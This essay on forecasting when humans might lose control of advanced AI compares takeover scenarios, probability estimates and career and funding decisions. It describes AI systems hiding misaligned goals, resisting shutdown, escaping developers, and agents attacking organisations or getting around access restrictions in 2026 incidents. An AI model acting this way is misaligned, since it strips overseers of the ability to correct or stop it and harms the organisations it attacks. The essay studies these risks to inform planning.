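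In the second scenario, some AI systems come to seek influence and behave well because that earns them trust. Once society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, these systems no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, because that might be the first time people were unable to recover. The last chance to change course and the visible disaster could then come very close together.

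In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI system that escapes from the company that built it. It gathers money and human helpers while staying hidden, and later causes a plague. They present the story as one way events could go, since they think the ending is much easier to predict than the route. They place the last chance to change course before anyone builds such a system, because they think people won't be able to correct it afterwards.

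The slowdown ending of AI 2027 requires Agent-4 to accept being shut down, or at least to be unable to prevent it. Agent-4 might be unable to prevent it because it is brilliant at research but poor at politics, or because the committee locks its memory before it learns about the vote. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), explores what might happen if Agent-4 resists. That scenario also gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only one month behind at the start of 2027.

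Both changes could move the last chance earlier. If Agent-4 can resist a shutdown, a vote in October may be too late, and the last chance may be the decision to put it in charge of computer security. If two competitors are a month behind, a slowdown at OpenBrain alone gains only a month before one of them has a similar system. But an AI with strong rivals can't safely wait for years. It might act before it was sure of winning, which would give people a warning.

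### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a scenario about what governments should do instead, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2040* describes a world where superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

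Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the early 2030s, both countries let AI improve at the same controlled rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment inside secure data centres.

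Plan A has two deadlines. The first is for the agreement, which has to be made before the race produces a system that people can't control. Alexander writes that the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to prepare. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that work has to start by 2028 or 2029, or earlier if people would lose control before superintelligence arrives.

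The other deadline is for solving alignment. The agreement would give the governments one or two decades to do this, after which a slowdown would no longer protect them. The team calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of its chips and used them to train a dangerous AI. But chips and algorithms will keep improving until small hidden projects can train dangerous systems, and arms control agreements often collapse.

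Around 2040, if everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. Handing over these decisions would also end much of people's ability to correct a mistake, so it resembles a point of no return. But people would choose the date, and could postpone it if they weren't satisfied with the evidence.

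One commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would ever see AI and China as parts of the same problem. The commenter also thought a government frightened enough to make such an agreement would probably take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves in private hands. These objections matter less for a recommendation than for a forecast, but they affect whether Plan A's first deadline is realistic. If politicians accept the danger only after a crisis, they may have very little time to prepare the inspections.

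| Scenario | Settling event | Date | Visible takeover | Gap | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Agent-5 wins the trust of the people who could switch it off | December 2027 | Mid-2030 | About 2.5 years | The committee and the president, until the end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending, for China's leaders | They rely on an alignment method that fails | First half of 2028 | Around 2030 | About 2 years | China's leaders and DeepCent, until they trust DeepCent-2 with security |
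| Christiano, gradual version | No single event | None given | Possibly never | Undefined | Voters, companies and governments, with less effect over time |
| Christiano, sudden version | Society can no longer recover if many AI systems fail together | None given | During a crisis | Possibly very short | Anyone who can reduce society's dependence on AI beforehand |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds a superintelligence | None given | After the AI has spread and gained resources in secret | Not specified | Governments, before anyone builds it |
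| AI Futures Project, Plan A | The two governments make a verified agreement | Before 2030 | None if the plan works | None | Both governments, who can then postpone the handover |

### Moving the vote to match the real pace of progress

The AI Futures Project's 2026 estimates of the real pace of progress ranged from 65% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. We can convert a date in the scenario by counting the months from its publication in April 2025 and dividing by the pace:

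converted date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the scenario's date ÷ pace)

At 65% of the scenario's pace, this calculation gives the same dates for the start and end of the scenario's 2027 as Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. The scenario's October 2027 vote comes 30 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, it would come after 40 months, in August 2028.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Committee votes | Last month of human control |
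|---|---|---|
| 100% | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2028 | November 2028 |
| 70% | November 2028 | February 2029 |
| 65% | February 2029 | May 2029 |

A delay of a few months could change who makes the decision. At 75% of the pace, the committee would meet during an American presidential election campaign. At 65%, it would meet a few weeks after a new president takes office, and the new officials might know little about the problem. The margin in the scenario is so small that replacing two officials could reverse the result.

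The conversion is much less certain than the months in the table suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured the pace before AI systems were doing most of the research, so it may not hold once they are. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe during 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. At 75% of the pace, the world would reach the scenario's January 2027 in August 2027. The next nine months of the story, up to the vote, could then take from about two months to almost four years, so the vote would fall between October 2027 and May 2031.

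The converted dates aren't medians either, because the original scenario was set in roughly the year its authors thought most likely, and changing how fast its events unfold doesn't turn that year into a median.

The date of open takeover may not move by the same proportion. It depends on how quickly AI systems can build factories and robots and how long they choose to wait. The 2026 grading didn't measure either. If people lose control in November 2028 and the gap between loss of control and attack stays at two and a half years, Consensus-1 would attack in about May 2031. If everything in the story slows down equally, it would attack in early 2032.

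### Scenarios as evidence

In every scenario here that ends in a sudden takeover, people lose control before the takeover becomes visible or at about the same time. This order is likely because a misaligned AI that can plan will try to hide its goals while people can still switch it off. By the time it acts openly, it will probably expect to win. In AI 2027, Agent-5 values reliability far more than speed, because a few years' delay matters very little to it compared with the risk of permanent defeat.

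But the reasoning holds only if the AI is patient and competent. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI might try to escape early, perhaps because it finds it hard to build a successor that shares its goals. It might also expect only a mild response if caught, since the company would still be racing. If it tried and failed, people would see an attempted takeover while they still had control.

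Scenarios that agree also aren't independent evidence. The same organisation published three of those discussed here, and Scott Alexander helped write two of them. Many people who write about AI takeover read and comment on each other's work. If they have all made the same mistake about how AI systems will behave, another scenario from the group will probably repeat it.

We can't tell from a scenario how likely its ending is. If a scenario has ten important steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Adding details makes a scenario more vivid and easier to believe, but also less likely. The ending can still be more likely than the scenario, because other routes might lead to it. To estimate the ending's probability, forecasters would have to consider all the important routes, including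 the less dramatic ones.

Stories also tend to exaggerate the importance of a single decision. Readers can easily follow a vote by ten people, and a branch in the plot lets the writer show that the future depends on what people do. Even the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, which tries to cover a wide range of possibilities with five scenarios, gives each one two paths. In reality, a slow series of budget decisions might matter more than any vote.

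EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* instead treats the loss of control as a race between AI systems' ability to evade monitoring and people's ability to detect misbehaviour. People need help from AI to keep up. If they fall behind, they can no longer trust that help, so they fall further behind. Suppose monitors catch 90% of the faults in the AI systems that will build the next monitors. Those next monitors might be good enough to catch 95%. If the first monitors had caught only 60%, the remaining faults might make the next ones worse, so that they caught only 40%. People could cross the threshold between these cases without anyone making a decision that seemed important.

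AI 2027 contains several earlier decisions that would suit this kind of model. The company lets its AI systems reason in a form that humans can't read, and hands its computer security to Agent-4. In August 2027, China approaches American diplomats about arms control, and they don't act on it. A better choice in any of these cases could have given the committee clearer evidence or more time. An outside observer in the scenario first hears about Agent-4 in October, when the newspaper publishes the memo, by which time most of those choices have been made.

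## Whether the date can be estimated

Real forecasters are in much the same position as the outside observer in *AI 2027*, because the most important facts are known only inside a few companies. Very few people have given a numerical estimate of when control would be lost. Far more have forecast an AI capability, usually with a date, or a catastrophe, often without saying when it would happen.

### Direct estimates

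In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a point of no return by 2030, and about a year later he gave a 20% chance of one within five years. These are still the clearest published probabilities for the point of no return itself. The five years in the second forecast are almost over, and the event doesn't seem to have happened. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, he announced that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026). People who work on AI risk probably had more influence that autumn than in 2021, though they might still have had too little to change the outcome.

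When a period passes without the event, the remaining probabilities go up in proportion. Someone who had given 20% to the first five years and 40% to the next ten should now give those ten years 50%, because 40 is half of the remaining 80. Kokotajlo expected to make this adjustment, but said five years of news about AI would also affect his estimate. If AI had developed roughly as he imagined, he would be more confident of a point of no return by 2036 than he had been at the start.

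Such forecasts may be scarce partly because people who expect an early date can't profit from them. In 2020, Kokotajlo looked for ways to bet on his timelines. He wanted money mainly to reduce AI risk, so winnings paid after the point of no return would be worth almost nothing to him. Someone could pay him immediately and collect later if he was wrong, but a cheap loan would serve him better.

More recently, in November 2026, Christiano estimated a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to the blogger Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from the same month, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily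 as they can.

The 50% has no time limit, so it could include takeovers long after the first superintelligence. Multiplying these figures gives 17%, but that is not the chance of losing control within a year. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano also sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years, though the report gives no probability for this. In the same report, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

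In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A summary at the top of the article says "this decade" instead, which moves the deadline from 2036 to around 2030. His estimate is also for extinction rather than lost control.

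Surveys and forecasting sites collect more opinions, but about related events. Portfolio gives the latest answers to a question from the survey series by Grace and colleagues about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of the American public. Playtech covers researchers' views on AI that improves itself, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers an MIT study of 24 kinds of harm. Metaculus has *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) and *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), which is about when the last human would die.

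| Event | Time limit | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | None | AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580 in the whole analysis) | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI becomes so advanced that humans can no longer control it | None given | 1,770 American adults, October 2025 | 63% think it somewhat or very likely |
| Self-improving AI is a major risk to humanity | Within five years | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible |
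| AI causes catastrophic harm of a given kind | By 2030 | 272 experts, late 2025 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds |
| Humans are extinct | Five years after AGI | 142 forecasters, October 2025 | 2% |
| The last human dies, if AI causes extinction | Before 2300 | 66 forecasters, January 2025 | Median 2046, middle half from 2032 to 2101 |

None of these questions is about when people will lose control. The MIT study has a deadline, but it counts losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack from which everyone recovered could qualify. The 2046 median assumes that AI causes extinction, so it doesn't show how likely such an extinction is. The 2% answer is also weak because the forecasters who gave it couldn't lose points for a bad outcome, since they would all be dead.

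The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and the change in wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap. The survey of researchers also has a selection problem. Only 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably gives too little weight to researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

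### From a capability date to a date of lost control

Capability forecasts are much more common. Kokotajlo gave his median for full automation of AI research in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates from the expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The table lists these forecasts with Metaculus's dates from July 2026 and the latest survey of researchers.

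| Who | Event | 50% date | What a forecast of lost control has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI does all AI research and development | End of 2028 | The time until AI could take over, and the chance that people prevent it |
| Metaculus forecasters | The first general AI system | October 2032 | Whether such a system could resist correction |
| AI researchers | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | The delay before anyone builds and uses them, or the years by which weaker AI could take over first |
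| FRI's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 | The chance that it never happens, and the time the panel takes to agree |

FRI's median date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing by 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. The overall 50% date is therefore later than 2050. It is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

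FRI also asks panellists to predict what the panel will later believe. In one question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a path like the "rapid" scenario. FRI first reported this result as an ordinary probability and later corrected the wording, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ because a panellist who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of her colleagues to disagree.

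With this method, a panel could vote every year on whether people were still able to change course, which would give an answer to questions about lost control. But after a quiet takeover, the panel would probably vote, wrongly, that people still could.

Even with a good estimate of the gap, a forecaster can't just add it to the median capability date. Suppose a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and people are equally likely to lose control immediately, three years later or twenty years later. The two medians add up to 2035. But if the arrival and the gap are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the long delays push the median date of lost control to 2045.

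### Multiplying four probabilities

Another approach is to choose a year and estimate the probability that people will have lost control by then. For a takeover by misaligned AI, four things have to be true by the end of that year:

P(control lost) = P(capable AI exists) × P(it is misaligned) × P(safeguards fail) × P(nobody can reverse course)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. "Safeguards" here means the developer's own measures, such as monitoring and limits on what the system can access. The last term covers everyone else who might step in, including governments and rival companies with their own AI. The following numbers are invented and apply to the end of 2032.

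| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI exists | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| It is misaligned | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Safeguards fail | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Nobody can reverse course | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| People have lost control | 0.6% | 7.5% | 34% |

The high estimate for each condition is at most three times the low one, but the final estimates differ by a factor of more than fifty. Two people could have fairly similar views about every step and still disagree about whether losing control by 2032 is a remote possibility or a one in three chance.

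The middle column can also mislead someone who estimates each row separately. A fierce race between companies might raise all four probabilities, because it would speed up AI, leave less time for alignment, weaken safeguards and make governments reluctant to intervene. If such a race (the high numbers) and careful development (the low numbers) are equally likely, the average for each row is the middle number. But the overall chance of losing control is then about 17%, more than twice the 7.5% from multiplying the averages.

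To get a date, a forecaster would repeat the calculation for every year. The total probability might level off below 50%, in which case there would be no median date. The calculation also leaves out scenarios in which people lose control without a misaligned AI taking over, such as Kokotajlo's persuasion example and gradual disempowerment, so its probability is too low for any definition of lost control that includes them.

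Most published forecasts estimate only when transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He also thinks alignment is hard to measure, because a system could hide its misalignment until it was too late. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

New evidence may not bring people's estimates together quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow that gap by about one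 point.

### What the 2026 evidence measures

An indicator can measure what AI is able to do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), or how far people can still intervene. Only the last bears directly on the date of lost control, because people who can reliably stop an AI still have control of it, even if it is capable and behaves badly.

METR measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

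A system's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To measure it, testers need to see the system fail enough long tasks. If it completes most of their tasks, they learn only that its horizon is longer than some number. At a doubling time of four months, a horizon of 16 hours in March would reach 64 hours by November, but METR couldn't reliably distinguish that from 200 hours with its tasks. This limitation matters more than METR's March correction, which cut recent values by up to 20%. At the same doubling time, a 20% cut sets the trend back by less than six weeks.

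Forecasters had come to rely on these horizons, which the AI Futures Project uses to estimate when AI will automate coding. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the estimated date about six months earlier. He made the change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so even the most measurable part of the forecast depends a good deal on judgement. A longer horizon also doesn't show whether a system would try to take power or whether its developer could switch it off.

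Developers' capability thresholds are less precise, but they lead to decisions. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber capability in February 2026 as a precaution, and placed GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category seven months later. It then limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That restriction is some evidence that people can still control access to a model whose capability is rated "Critical". But OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

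A test by Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer to measuring propensity. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference could mean that Astra was more inclined to attack, or only that it was better at completing attacks. If both models had started an attack in 30% of runs, a difference in skill would explain the whole result.

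Agents also attacked real organisations in 2026. In July, during a cyber test at OpenAI, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April.

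Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. The attack is strong evidence that agents can act together outside their authorised scope, and it should raise estimates of the probability that safeguards will fail. It is much weaker evidence that people couldn't reverse the results, since OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they had done.

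AI companies then showed that they could still stop some of their own work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

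These pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that companies hadn't lost control of their most advanced systems. They also count against the view that people no longer want to switch AI off. But an unreleased model is easy to delay, since nobody depends on it yet. The companies also chose to pause, and might choose differently under more pressure. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

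A pause at one company might also fail to keep the technology under control. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. According to Zvi, Christiano also worries that companies and governments wouldn't notice in time that things were going wrong. As far as anyone knows, no AI system tried to prevent the pauses of 2026, so they are little evidence of whether people could stop a system that tried to prevent a pause.

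The question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, on the forecasting site Manifold, comes close to testing this. It asks whether developers will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, such as acquiring a large amount of computing power on its own. However, it resolves "yes" if they try, whether or not they succeed. Forecasters would learn more about human control if the question also covered how long the developers took to notice the behaviour and whether the shutdown worked.

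The Hugging Face attack is one example of how long a developer can take to notice what its agents have done. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A week may be soon enough at the present pace of AI research, but in the autumn of *AI 2027*, about a year's progress happens in that time.

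## What the choice of target changes in careers, funding and policy

Forecasters can't yet say whether people would lose control of AI before or after it becomes transformative, or how many years apart the two would be. A student choosing a degree or a foundation choosing grants has to decide anyway, but can at least work out whether the answer would change the decision.

### Four projects and three deadlines

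Kokotajlo warned in *The date of AI Takeover* that slow career plans may pay off only after it is too late. To see how much this matters for a particular project, we can define its value as:

value = effect if it is in time × probability that it delivers before the deadline

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord splits a forecast Kokotajlo made in early 2026 by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Ord treats Kokotajlo's target, AI that matches top experts, as transformative AI.

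Suppose a project delivers in January 2033, when the next term ends. If the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, the project has a 63% chance of being too late. If people lose control two years before transformative AI, the project is also too late when transformative AI arrives in 2033 or 2034. Assuming the probability is spread evenly within each term, that adds half of the following term's 13%, raising the chance to about 70%. If people instead lose control three years after transformative AI, the project is too late only when transformative AI arrives before January 2030, which has a probability of about 37%.

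Moving the deadline two years earlier therefore adds only 7 percentage points to the chance of being too late, while moving it three years later removes 26. Kokotajlo thinks transformative AI is much more likely to arrive between 2029 and 2033 than in the following four years, so removing those years from the period of danger greatly reduces the chance of being too late.

In the table, we apply the same method to four projects that start in January 2027. The delivery dates are invented. We spread the 28% for the present term evenly over 2026, 2027 and 2028.

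| Project | Delivers in January | In time if control is lost two years before transformative AI | In time if control is lost when it arrives | In time if control is lost three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | 2029 | 54% | 72% | 100% |
| New organisation | 2030 | 46% | 63% | 91% |
| Treaty | 2031 | 37% | 54% | 81% |
| Doctorate | 2033 | 30% | 37% | 63% |

The best choice also depends on how much each project would achieve if it finished in time. Suppose the treaty would then reduce risk 1.4 times as much as the research agenda, after allowing for the chance that governments refuse to sign. The treaty is the better choice if people lose control when transformative AI arrives or three years afterward. If they lose control two years before it arrives, the research agenda is slightly better.

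The target hardly affects the choice between the research agenda and the new organisation. The organisation has to achieve 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as the agenda to be worth choosing, whichever deadline is right.

To be equally worthwhile, the doctorate has to achieve about 1.9 times as much as the research agenda if the deadline is transformative AI, and 1.6 times as much if the deadline is three years later. The earliest deadline lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.8, which makes the doctorate slightly more attractive relative to the agenda, although both become less valuable. The doctorate loses less because it mostly helps if AI arrives late, and few of those futures are close enough to the deadline for two years to matter.

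Hardly anyone can estimate the effect of a research agenda or a doctorate to within a factor of two, so the choice of target will seldom settle which of two AI projects is better. It matters more to someone deciding whether to do either project at all. A foundation that could pay for malaria treatment instead of doctorates should care a lot whether the doctorates have a 30% or a 63% chance of being finished in time.

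The table most undervalues projects that do some good before they are complete. A new organisation might publish useful work in its first year, and a doctoral student might publish in her third. A treaty achieves little until governments sign it, but it could then change the deadline for everyone else. If a treaty signed in January 2031 delayed transformative AI by three years, and people lost control when it arrived, the chance of finishing the doctorate in time would rise from 37% to 54%.

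The four projects may also have different deadlines. Governments could still sign a treaty after AI companies had stopped listening to outside researchers, but a new research result is useless if nobody who builds AI will adopt it. This is Davis's objection to a single date, and it means that planning requires a separate estimate of when each project would stop working.

### Hedging across dates

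Ord uses transformative AI as his deadline because he expects it to disrupt any unfinished plan. But his main advice is to plan for a wide range of dates, which would be sensible with any target. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

He expects many ministers to misuse this uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because the experts also think it may stay quiet. Waiting for a better forecast won't help, because the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, when governments will have time only for crude responses.

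Ord wants governments, universities and charities to do more about early dates than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early date, not just hedging against one.

If transformative AI comes in 2035, the world may look very different. The United States will have had another president or two, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, and export controls may have pushed China into building an excellent chip industry. High unemployment could have made the public far more willing to regulate AI. People who warned about AI may have lost influence because so many years passed without a catastrophe. Ord therefore recommends putting some effort into ideas that couldn't work today, and being more careful about claims that would look foolish in 2035.

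He also thinks people give up on slow projects too easily. He once believed it was too late to write another book about existential risk, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

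On Kokotajlo's distribution, there is about a 47% chance that a book begun in March 2026, when Ord published his essay, would be too late. Ord and Kokotajlo therefore differ by 27 points about the same book and target. Moving Kokotajlo's deadline two years earlier would raise his 47% by about 17 points. For a project of this length, the choice of forecaster can matter more than the choice of event to forecast.

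### Whether early dates deserve most of the effort

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied under Ord's essay that most people should focus on short timelines. He agreed that the date is very uncertain, but thought the same amount of work would achieve more if AI comes soon.

He gave several reasons. Few people are working on the problem now, so each can contribute more. They can design their work for companies and technology they already know. An early arrival is also more dangerous, and he thinks work usually achieves more where the risk is higher. He added that people plan better when thinking about something close and concrete.

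Greenblatt also estimates about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

The extra leverage needed to justify his advice depends on how likely AI is to come early and how much value the early project keeps if AI comes late. Suppose one project helps only if AI comes within about three years, and another helps only if it comes later. With a 25% chance of early arrival, the early project needs more than three times the leverage of the late one. With Ord's 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, it needs more than nine times. The two forecasts are for different milestones, which may explain part of the gap between them. If the early project keeps half its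 value when AI comes late, the thresholds fall to 1.2 and about 1.6 times.

Greenblatt's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that early work stays useful. The claim is plausible for methods of monitoring AI systems and for the experience researchers gain. It is less plausible for a relationship with one official or a safety plan written for one company, since both could be gone by 2035.

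Ord later agreed, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that work on short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. That is easier for a foundation with fifty grants than for a person with one career, who may do better to specialise and rely on others to cover the remaining dates.

Two months before Ord's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined leverage in more detail in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They asked how much people could achieve if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

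MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Humanity might avoid an AI takeover and still end up under a dictatorship, for instance, or permanently adopt bad values. They calculate the benefit of work against takeover as:

benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

In the appendix to the forum version of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second term by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that it gives power to people with good enough values, and that it then reasons its way to good decisions. The future after a 2035 arrival is worth 1.29 times as much as the future after a 2027 arrival by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's.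 On these estimates, a person who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Taylor and MacAskill call the note rough, and several of the probabilities are guesses. Taylor gives a 57% chance of good enough values after a 2027 arrival, while MacAskill gives 16%. But much of that disagreement cancels out when they compare one date with another, so the ratios between dates are more useful than the separate estimates.

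MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have enough extra leverage in the 2027 case to focus on it. Funders probably don't have enough, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively without time to train researchers or set up organisations. They might achieve more around 2035, when they could also pay for large amounts of AI labour. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people working to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover focus on dates as late as 2045. Greenblatt said the case for this last kind of work was the objection he found most sympathetic, though he wasn't convinced that the work should receive a large share of the effort.

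The growth of the effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, is another reason for funders to wait. The community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and after eight years at those rates it would be two to six times as large. But governments and other donors would probably also be spending more by then, so each extra dollar might achieve less.

MacAskill and Taylor also expect takeoff to be slower if AI research is automated later. If they are right, the gap between transformative AI and lost control would probably be longer for late arrivals than for early ones, which could change the ranking of projects more than any of the fixed gaps in the table. Suppose people lose control immediately if transformative AI arrives before 2029, but two years after its arrival otherwise. The research agenda's chance of being in time stays at 72%, while the doctorate's rises from 37% to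 54%. The doctorate then has to achieve only 1.3 times as much as the agenda, instead of 1.9.

### Policies that would move the date

Another of Ord's commenters thought people spent too much effort on alignment and too little on gaining time. A delay helps every unfinished project. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, if people lose control when transformative AI arrives, a one-year delay adds about nine percentage points to each of the four projects' chances of finishing in time.

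The choice of target affects which policies count as a delay. Suppose a government requires a qualified person to approve everything AI does in law, medicine and accounting. Companies would adopt AI more slowly, and economic growth might speed up five years later than it otherwise would. But AI companies could continue to automate their own research, so the date of lost control might not move. A limit on automated AI research could delay the loss of control while existing products kept spreading through the economy.

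In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to work with other countries to help build the technical and regulatory tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but weren't asking for one now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

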